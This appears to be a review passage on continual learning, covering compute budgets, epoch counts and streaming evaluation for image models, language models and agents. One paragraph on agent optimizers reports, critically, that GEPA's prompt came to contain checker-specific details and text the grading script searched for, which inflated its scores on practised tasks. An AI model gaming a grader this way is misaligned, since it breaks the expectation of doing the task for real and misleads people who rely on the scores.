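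### What a paper should report

The phrase "one epoch, batch size 10" leaves out most of what determines how often a network trains on an example. A reader also needs the number of updates per incoming batch, the number of replayed images in each update, the buffer size and the rule for filling the buffer. With this information, the reader can calculate the epoch equivalents and estimate how unevenly the learner used the stream. The table does this for three methods that different researchers have called online or streaming.

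| | ER, CIFAR-100, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues | GDumb, CIFAR-10, 512 passes | CIOSL, CIFAR-10, Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch equivalents | 6 | 5.3 | 33 |
| Uses of an image that never enters the buffer | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average uses of each place in the buffer | 75 | 512 | 1,600 |
| Training before the stream | None | None | Frozen extractor pre-trained on ImageNet, and an offline start on a few examples |
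| Training needed before a test | None | New network from scratch | None |
| Choice of settings | 200 trials on the first four tasks | Several networks and numbers of passes compared | One loss weight chosen from final results on a test dataset |

CIOSL meets the strictest definition of a stream and has the highest count, though it trains only the last layers of its network. ER and GDumb have almost the same total but use the data in opposite ways, so papers should report the uses of stored and unstored images separately.

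A paper should report the number of tuning trials, the tasks they used, and whether those tasks also count towards the score. It should also report whether the learner altered repeated images. Ten updates on identical images and ten on altered ones give the same epoch equivalents, but they had opposite effects on CIFAR-100 in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

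## Tests in which the data stream does not wait for the learner

Epoch equivalents measure how much a learner trains, but on most single-pass benchmarks the next batch arrives only after the model has finished with the current one, whether it made one update or ten. The one-epoch, batch-of-ten setting that Li and colleagues used, for example, does not limit how long the learner may spend on a batch. Seo, Koh and Choi (2025) object in *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling* that a single epoch requires much more computation for some methods than for others, which makes comparisons unfair.

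*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark whose scores account for training delay. It gives the example of a service that checks 350,000 tweets per minute for misinformation while learning from them. If the model needs ten minutes to train on one minute of tweets, about 3.1 million more arrive before it finishes, and the service must classify them with an outdated model.

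### How training cost becomes skipped data

At each step, a new batch of images arrives and the current model predicts the labels. The true labels then become available, and the model may train on the batch. The next batch arrives on schedule even if training is still running. Until training ends, the model predicts with its old weights. It then starts training on the newest batch.

If training on one batch takes the time in which the stream delivers $k$ batches, the learner skips $k-1$ batches per update and trains on $1/k$ of the stream. In the bound from Wang, Geng and colleagues, the number of examples the learner has time to process would shrink by a factor of $k$. Ghunaim and colleagues set $k$ to 1 for plain experience replay (ER) and calculate it for other methods from their number of arithmetic operations relative to ER.

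Suppose a fast learner needs one step per update and a slow learner needs two. Over six batches, they proceed as follows.

| Batch | Fast learner has trained on | Slow learner has trained on | Slow learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Trains on batch 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | Skips batch 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | Trains on batch 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Skips batch 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | Trains on batch 5 |
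| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 | Skips batch 6 |

The slow learner trains on half the data, and its predictions also come from an older model. How much this matters depends on how fast the data change. Suppose a model gets 80% of a batch right if it has already trained on the same topic and 20% otherwise. If one topic lasts all six batches, the fast learner averages 70% and the slow one 60%. If the topic changes every two batches, the fast learner averages 50% and the slow one 20%, because each topic has ended by the time the slow learner finishes training on it.

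These averages are online accuracies. If $a_s$ is the accuracy on batch $s$ before the model trains on it, online accuracy after $t$ batches is

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} a_s.$$

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this procedure prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation. It is fair in that the model has never trained on the images it classifies. But it only measures accuracy on the images arriving now, so a model that has forgotten the early tasks, and therefore has a low average accuracy, may still get a high online accuracy.

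### Fast and slow streams of photographs

Ghunaim and colleagues ran their test on CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs ordered by timestamp. The model must identify which of 712 locations each photograph comes from. The mix of photographs changes gradually, without task boundaries. They used the first 5% of the stream for tuning and held out 1% of the rest. The network was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. At each step it received 128 new images and 128 from a replay buffer, so ER made one update on 256 images.

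In the fast stream, ER only just keeps up, and methods that need more computation fall behind. The comparison adds three methods to those from earlier sections. RWalk penalises changes to important weights, PoLRS trains three copies of the model to adjust its learning rate, and GSS selects a varied set of images for the buffer. ACE is the loss used in ER-ACE.

| Method | Cost relative to ER | Share of batches used for training | Online accuracy, 10,000 stored | Online accuracy, 40,000 stored |
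|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 1 | All | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | 1 | All | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| LwF | 4/3 | 3/4 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 1/2 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 1/3 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| MIR | 5/2 | 2/5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| GSS | 6 | 1/6 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

Accuracy falls as methods require more computation, except that MIR does worse than its computation would suggest. ER also stayed ahead when the stream ran twice as fast and even ER had to skip every other batch. The slower methods may have been at a disadvantage because Ghunaim and colleagues chose learning rates in tests without delay. They did so because the speed of a real stream is often unknown in advance.

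To test whether the slower methods lost only because they trained on fewer images, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed ER down. Their version, ER--, skips as many batches as the method it is compared with and makes extra updates on each batch it trains on. It still beat all of those methods, by up to 3.5 points, but it did worse than ordinary ER. Against RWalk, for example, ER-- makes two updates on every second batch, while ER makes one on every batch. The total number of updates is the same, so on this stream a learner with limited time does better to train once on every batch than twice on half of them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of skipping images from the effect of predicting with an older model.

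More hardware could let a computationally demanding method keep up, so they also tested a slow stream, in which every method has time to train on every batch. ER needs less time than the other methods, so a version called ER++ makes additional updates until it uses as much computation as its competitor. RWalk beat ordinary ER on the slow stream but lost to ER++. PoLRS lost to ER++ by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. On a benchmark that pauses the stream, RWalk would have looked like an improvement over ER, though the gain came from extra computation that ER could have used better.

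When matched to GSS, ER++ makes six updates per batch, which is equivalent to about 12 epochs of training instead of 2. Its online accuracy reached up to 35%, compared with 20% for ER, so repeated updates helped a great deal, at least by this measure. On the much smaller CIFAR-100, in random order, LwF and MIR outperformed ER++ by less than half a point.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On the held-out photographs from earlier in the stream, all methods scored close to ER, and MIR and GSS, which had the lowest online accuracy, scored slightly higher than ER. Ghunaim and colleagues consider this test less relevant to a live stream because, for example, a stream of photographs of electronic devices will rarely include devices from decades ago.

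### High online accuracy without looking at the images

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, question whether online accuracy measures learning. They built a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On CLOC, using the last ten labels, it got 17% right, against 2% for their random baseline. They also tested it on CGLM, a stream of landmark photographs in 10,788 classes, ordered by upload time. There it repeated the previous label and was right half the time, presumably because people upload several photographs of the same place in a row.

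On CLOC with 40,000 stored images, ER scores 20.3%, only about three points above the blind classifier, and RWalk, PoLRS, MIR and GSS score below it. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have scored exactly the same part of the stream, but repeated labels could account for a large share of the online accuracy in the fast stream.

Hammoud and colleagues then trained a network to exploit these repetitions. Their method, OverAdapt, freezes a network pre-trained on a billion Instagram images, except for the last layer, which it trains on the most recent data. They measured retention as the final model's accuracy on held-out images from the whole stream. Researchers who use CLOC call this backward transfer, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined that term as a change in accuracy. The table compares OverAdapt with two methods that train every layer of a network pre-trained on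 ImageNet, one on recent images and the other on images drawn at random from everything seen so far.

| Training | CGLM, online accuracy | CGLM, retention | CLOC, online accuracy | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Whole network, recent images | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Whole network, random past images | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt has the best online accuracy but forgets nearly everything it has learned. Hammoud and colleagues argue that quick adaptation does not require such forgetting, because a model that remembers the Eiffel Tower should be better at recognising new photographs of it in different weather.

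Near-future accuracy is a model's accuracy on images that arrive $S$ examples after its latest training data, where $S$ is the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. $S$ is 256 on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. With this gap, methods that trained on recent images lost about 70 points on CGLM, while those that sampled from all past data scored about the same as before and now ranked highest.

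Repeated updates also seem to help less when measured by near-future accuracy than by online accuracy. On CLOC, the best near-future accuracy was about 13% with one update per batch and 16% with five. In the test by Ghunaim and colleagues, ER++ gained up to 15 points in online accuracy. The studies differ in their methods and storage rules, but extra updates on the newest batch also help a model fit that batch's labels, so some of the ER++ gain may not reflect better image recognition.

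Methods that need little computation still mostly do best under the new measure. With one update per batch on CGLM, ACM, from *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), did best at 29%. It stores every example and labels a new image by its nearest neighbours among them, so it trains no network. Training only the last layer came second at 21%. When the learner had time for ten updates per batch, a full network with a cosine-based output layer did best at 38%.

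### Limiting updates instead of passes

A learner that skips a batch could store it and train on it later. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner keep all past data and reuse any of it without limit, but gives it a fixed number of updates per time step.

Their largest benchmark starts with a network already trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, which remain available, and adds 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes in 20 steps of 60,000. Each step allows 400 updates on batches of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images counting repeats. That is enough for ten epochs over the new images if the learner trains only on those. If it draws from all stored images instead, it can cover about 40% of them at the fifth step and 25% at the last.

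A simple baseline that drew training images evenly from all stored data, or evenly from all classes, matched or beat almost every other method. Training only on the current step's images, which makes the most repeated use of new data, caused the network to forget the original ImageNet classes. More careful ways of choosing images took so much computation that they left time for only half the updates, and the models ended up worse. Corrections to the output layer helped only in some streams.

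Distillation methods also scored below the baseline. On the large benchmark the gap was about one point (64.0% against the baseline's 64.9% when classes arrived in sequence), and on CGLM it was about nine points (26.4% against 35.7%). Part of the smaller gap may come from how compute was counted. Prabhu and colleagues assume that a forward pass takes half as much compute as a backward pass, or a third of a full update. A distillation method needs one extra forward pass per update, so it should get three quarters of the baseline's updates, or 300 per step. They gave it two thirds, or 267. Ghunaim and colleagues used the three-quarters figure, counting LwF as using 4/3 as much compute as ER. Thirty-three more updates per step could plausibly close the one-point gap but not the nine-point gap on CGLM.

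The size of the budget mattered more. On CGLM, distillation that matches raw outputs, the best-known form, trailed the baseline by 11.4 points with 40 updates per step and by 3.9 with 400. The ranking never reversed in this range, but the gap shrank with more training, much as multi-epoch benchmarks would suggest.

The three 2023 studies share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies. Each also starts from a strong pre-trained network, and most of their comparisons use very large datasets.

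### Whether time or access to data is the real constraint

Prabhu and colleagues base their design on cost. Storing CLEAR, a continual learning dataset of dated photographs, costs a few cents a month at Google's cloud prices, while one training run of about 300,000 updates costs around $100. Limiting storage therefore saves almost nothing. The argument is weaker for their own benchmark, where a month of storage costs $10 and the budgeted run costs $35, so four months of storage would cost more than the run.

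They also reject privacy as a reason for small buffers. Where the law or a company's policy requires deletion, even a small replay buffer breaks the rule, because the algorithm, not the rule, decides which examples to keep. Deleting the examples also does not remove what the model has learned from them. Researchers have reconstructed many training images from a trained network's weights alone. If the purpose is to make the model forget certain people's data, a method that prevents forgetting works against it.

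These points weaken the case for a small buffer more than the case for a single pass. A camera without storage, or a service whose users have not agreed to let it keep their images, cannot go back over old data. But the rules Prabhu and colleagues describe typically allow a company to keep data for a few months. The company can then train for many epochs on recent data but cannot use older data, which is closer to the multi-epoch protocol than to a stream that shows each example once.

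Some tests limit both storage and computation. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) adapts a model to sample images from a new setting in one pass. It rules out several passes of self-supervised training (training without labels) because they would require keeping the images and would take 18 to 416 times the computation that the method adds to its single pass. Since a ban on storage and a tight computing budget both lead to this protocol, it would be hard to tell from the results which one matters.

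### Budgeted tests since 2025

Newer work tends to limit both computation and memory. Seo and colleagues propose measuring computation in arithmetic operations and memory in total bytes, including any stored outputs and extra copies of the model. By this measure, a method that stores 2,000 images and an old network for distillation uses more memory than one that stores only the images. *Ferret* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep up with fast streams by splitting the training computation into stages that run in parallel. Updates then use gradients calculated for slightly older weights, and the method corrects for this.

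Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, state the budget in terms of the stream itself. If a device can spend $P$ operations per second on training, and batches of $b$ images arrive at $r$ images per second, the budget per batch is

$$F_{\text{avail}} = \frac{Pb}{r}.$$

If a method needs $F_{\text{req}}$ operations per batch and the device can perform $F_{\text{avail}}$ operations before the next batch arrives, the method skips $\max(0,\ F_{\text{req}}/F_{\text{avail}} - 1)$ batches per update. Doubling the speed of the stream has the same effect as halving the speed of the device.

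The high, medium and low budgets equal three, two and one forward passes over the incoming batch. They allow much less computation than the fast stream on CLOC, where ER kept up by definition. ER trains on ten new and ten replayed images, and a training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so each step needs the equivalent of six passes over the incoming batch. ER therefore trains on every second batch under the high budget. Under the low budget, it trains on every sixth batch and GSS on one in 36.

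The table shows online accuracy on two datasets. aL-SAR, the method by Seo and colleagues, saves computation by freezing layers when training them would gain little.

| Method | CIFAR-100, high budget | CIFAR-100, low budget | CLEAR-100, high budget | CLEAR-100, low budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 28.6 | 19.4 | 73.1 | 52.2 |
| ACE | 24.0 | 17.5 | 76.6 | 62.7 |
| aL-SAR | 24.0 | 18.9 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
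| MIR | 8.2 | 4.9 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| GSS | 9.7 | 6.1 | 30.6 | 4.8 |
| DuoCL | 36.6 | 36.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 |

ER is no longer always the best of the older methods. Across four datasets and three budgets, it leads them in five of the 12 comparisons, while ACE leads in four and aL-SAR in three. The compute-heavy methods MIR and GSS still do badly throughout, so this work by a different group supports the main finding from 2023.

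DuoCL barely loses accuracy when the budget shrinks because most of its learning needs no gradient updates. The network must compute the features of each incoming image anyway to make a prediction. DuoCL adds them to two running sums, $G$ for how the features vary together and $C$ for how they relate to the classes, and calculates the output layer directly:

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. This costs at most about 1% of even the low budget. For a frozen network the sums do not depend on the order of the images, as with the class means that Janson and colleagues used, and a second pass would change the classifier very little. All past examples count equally, so the classifier has no special incentive to repeat the latest labels.

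In the background, DuoCL also trains the network on a sample of recent images and adjusts the two sums to the changed features. This training matters when the data move away from the pre-training data. It raised accuracy by about four points over the frozen version on CIFAR images with added noise or altered contrast. On ordinary CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with a budget of one training pass per incoming batch, the frozen version reached 85.6% final accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the full method and 44.9% for ER. So most of the advantage over ER comes from good pre-trained features and a classifier that never skips a batch.

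All these budgets count training but either ignore prediction or assume it adds the same amount for every method. That is reasonable for image classifiers, but with a language model, prediction can take longer than training. The online test of *CaLLM*, which adapts a language model, took 19.3 hours, with 72.3% of that time spent testing on each new chunk of data and 18.4% spent training. A method that needed no training would therefore have saved less than a fifth of the time.

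## Repeated and one-time access in tests of language models and agents

Like image benchmarks, tests of language models differ in how often a system may return to the same material before the final score. Researchers who fine-tune a language model on a series of tasks usually make several passes over each one, while those who keep pre-training a model on newly collected web pages often make less than one full pass over them. Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line, can also attempt the same task many times without any change to the model's weights.

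### Epochs per task in fine-tuning

Continual instruction tuning trains a language model on one set of instructions and answers after another. *TRACE* (2023), a widely used benchmark for it, has eight tasks in a fixed order, including classification, code completion and reasoning. Each task has 5,000 training and 500 test examples, according to *SAE-FD* (2026). *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained for three to seven epochs on each of these tasks. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, trains LLaVA-1.5-7B for ten epochs per task.

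The same benchmark uses one epoch for reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model for its own good answers instead of training it on given ones. Within that epoch, however, the model writes 32 answers to each input.

Researchers sometimes take the number of epochs from earlier work. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) used three to keep its results comparable with a previous study, although validation loss was rising. The training loss fell in steps, dropping sharply at the start of each epoch. During the first epoch every example is new to the model, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. From the second epoch on, the loss is measured on examples the model has already trained on, and a sudden drop at that point is a sign of memorisation.

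The 2025 and 2026 literature on continual fine-tuning appears to lack a direct comparison of one epoch per task with several. The closest is in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, where Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) compared two epochs with three. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use or bar exam questions, and measured forgetting as the drop in the model's average score on nine earlier abilities, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. A third epoch at the same learning rate improved performance on the new task only marginally, while two epochs at a higher learning rate improved it more.

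The learning rate also had a large effect on forgetting. On the chemistry questions, the settings with the best combined result raised accuracy by 34.6 points and lowered scores on earlier abilities by 1.4 points. Choosing settings by the chemistry score alone gained another 2.2 points but increased the loss on earlier abilities to 8.5 points. Joshi and colleagues say severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer epochs alone would not have prevented it. They infer this from two-epoch runs and did not test one epoch. Their inference is consistent with results from Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that learning rate and batch size greatly changed forgetting in image classifiers even at one epoch per task.

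The search for settings tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for ordinary fine-tuning, a total of 42 epochs over a task's data before counting repeated runs. A shorter search, which lowers the learning rate whenever scores on earlier abilities drop by more than two points, needed only four combinations and found equally good settings for two of the three tasks. The tool-use test set had only 97 examples, all of which were used both to choose the settings and to report the result.

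### Less than one epoch of web data

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) sets a budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) instead of a number of epochs. The model trains on 114 monthly collections of web pages in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. The total budget is 220 or 440 billion tokens. The first month gets 110 billion, and the other 113 months share the rest equally. The model therefore trains on about 1 or 2.9 billion tokens from each later month, roughly 4% or 11% of the 25 billion or so that the sample holds for an average month.

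The first month may be an exception. Training for that month used 110 billion tokens, more than twice what the sample should contain for even the largest month, so the model probably trained on some pages more than once unless the researchers also used the rest of that month's data.

For later months, comparing the two budgets is like an epoch sweep, except that the larger budget triples the amount of new text per month instead of repeating the same text. The table shows results for the 3-billion-weight model. Each figure is the average loss per token minus that of a reference model trained on all months together, so lower is better. With replay, half of each month's budget goes to text from earlier months.

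| Training | Tokens per month | Earlier months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 1 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| New text only | 2.9 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half replay | 1 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Half replay | 2.9 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |

More training without replay improved the model on the current month but made it worse on earlier ones, while more training with replay improved it on both. *Formalizing Forgetting* found a similar increase in forgetting when small image classifiers received more unrepeated data per task, so the effect is not limited to small networks. Unlike a small buffer of stored images, replay of any month after the first can supply pages that the model has not seen before, because each of those months holds more text than the model reads from it.

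The best replay run also lowered the peak learning rate from month to month. On the earlier months, it came within 0.001 of a series of seven models retrained from scratch, and it beat them on the current month, with 62% less computation. As in the single-pass image tests, tuning on a short sequence poorly predicted results on the full one. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tuned on the first ten months, where lower learning rates than the one they chose brought almost no benefit. Over the full sequence, lower rates noticeably reduced forgetting but made results on the current month somewhat worse.

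### Agents that can rerun their tasks

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompt, tools and control code around the model. Developers can improve the harness automatically with an optimizer, which runs the agent on a set of tasks, looks at what went wrong, edits the harness and tries again. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested whether such gains last when new tasks arrive.

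Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi used tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent solves problems on a command line and a script checks the result. Each optimizer first had 200 attempts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks, or about 17 attempts per task if spread evenly. They then tested each improved agent on those 12 tasks and ten new hard ones. Finally, each optimizer had another 200 attempts with all 22 tasks. Every test ran each task twice.

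The study compared three optimizers. GEPA rewrites the prompt after reflecting on earlier attempts. Meta Harness edits the harness code. RELAI-VCL can edit both, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The table shows the percentage of successful trials. The study reports the new tasks separately only for RELAI-VCL, so the other figures in that column were calculated in the same way from the published rates.

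| Agent | 12 practised tasks | Ten new tasks | All 22, after first round | All 22, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 62.5 | 50 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 35 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 70 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 65 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA gained 8 points on the tasks it had practised and lost 15 on the new ones. Its prompt had grown from five lines to 103 and contained lessons for three named practice tasks, with file paths and details of what the checking script expected. After the second round, the prompt was 195 lines long and had lessons for two more tasks, including text that the checker searched for in the output. GEPA's recovery to 72.7% is therefore weak evidence that it made the agent better at command-line work in general.

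Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi attribute RELAI-VCL's lead to its check for broken tasks, but they work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and the numbers are small. On the ten new tasks alone, Meta Harness had 14 successes in 20 trials and RELAI-VCL had 13. After the second round, RELAI-VCL had 34 successes in 44 trials and GEPA had 32. The study doesn't repeat the optimization, so it can't show how much an optimizer's result varies from run to run. Meta Harness fell to 59.1% after a round in which every new version did worse than the existing agent. Keeping the old version would have left it at 68.2%.

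All three optimizers need tasks that they can rerun and a reliable way to check the result. RELAI-VCL's safeguard also depends on these, since the only way to know that a change has broken an old task is to run it again. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi acknowledge that both are rare in real use. A company often has the record of one failed attempt, incomplete information about the cause, and no way to reproduce the failure or confirm a fix.

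### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to one-time access. Its 301 problems form six sequences: fixing bugs in two code repositories, tracking radio transmitters, estimating patient survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The problems in a sequence share something that the agent can discover only by working on them. In the database sequence, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

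Each problem comes up once per run. The agent may take many steps on a problem, such as up to 15 exploratory queries per database question, but cannot return to it afterwards. The conditions behind the problems do recur, however. For example, an opponent that calls every bet plays the first 20 poker hands and returns for hands 51 to 60, so the benchmark can test whether the agent still remembers how to beat that opponent.

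A strong model may score well without learning anything during the run. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system in two ways, once with its memory carried from problem to problem and once with a reset before each problem. If $\bar r^{\text{carried}}$ and $\bar r^{\text{reset}}$ are the two average scores and $r_{\max}$ is the highest achievable one, the normalized gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{carried}} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}.$$

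On the radio sequence, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51 out of 1 with its history and 0.22 without it, a gain of about 38% of the available improvement. Knowledge from pre-training raises both averages, so its effect largely cancels out in the gain. The single-pass scores of pre-trained image models do not correct for this knowledge.

The simplest system, in-context learning, keeps the whole history of the run in the model's prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it had the highest average gain, 25.4%, and the highest average reward. Asawa and colleagues conclude that in-context learning beats systems designed to manage memory. The systems that use GPT-5.4 can be compared most directly. The table shows their gains in the paper and on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026, with the cost of a full run.

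| System with GPT-5.4 | What it keeps | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Whole history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, ten retrieved at each step | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex | History, compressed when long | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | A playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | Notes the model writes itself | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

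Mem0 matches in-context learning on gain in the paper and is ahead on the leaderboard, though its reward is lower in both. On the database sequence, Mem0's total gain was clearly higher, at 12.9 against 8.3. Plain in-context learning therefore wins on average reward and against most memory systems, but not against every system on every measure. The notepad's gain doubled between the paper and the leaderboard, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

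The gains are also less certain than their published error margins suggest. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs with memory for every system except Codex, but they ran each system only once with resets, and the margins leave out the variation in the reset runs. They did not test methods that update the model's weights. In late November, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, none of which used models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

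Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into the part from the first problem after each change of conditions and the part from all other problems. For GPT-5.4 with in-context learning, almost none of the gain came from the first part. They conclude that the model learned mostly through repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost information when the conditions changed. But the formula weights the first part by the share of problems that come right after a change, which is only a few per cent in the longer sequences, so this part should be small even for a system that remembers well.

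### Rerunning a task and rereading a record

The agent optimizers' repeated trials are the closest parallel to training epochs. GEPA's score on practised tasks poorly predicted its score on new ones, much as a model's fit to repeated images is a poor predictor of its performance on new images. The model's weights did not change, so repeated trials can cause overfitting through the prompt alone. Continual Learning Bench limits this within a run, but the problems stay the same across runs. A developer who adjusts a memory system over many runs would therefore have repeated access to them, as happens when image methods are tuned.

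The parallel doesn't hold for a record that the agent keeps in its prompt. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that classical continual learning assumes a system learns before deployment, by gradient updates to its weights. An agent that learns in context does none of this. In the radio sequence, the record of the first of 90 scans stays in the prompt for the other 89, so the model rereads it at least 89 times. These rereadings count as zero epoch equivalents because they involve no training. They also can't overwrite anything, whereas an extra epoch on new images can damage what a network learned from old ones.

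Rereading takes computation, and a long history eventually exceeds what the model can take in at once. A record of an attempt is also less complete than a stored image and its label, which contain everything a second epoch would supply. For example, the record of a poker hand shows how the opponent responded to the agent's bet, but not how it would have responded to a different one. The agent could learn that only by playing the hand again, which Continual Learning Bench does not allow.

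An agent can keep a record and still use it poorly. In one sales run, the agent decided it had overestimated New York demand for a bed frame, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. One round later, it decided it had underestimated demand, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year. The earlier sales data were still available, but each time the agent gave most weight to the latest feedback.
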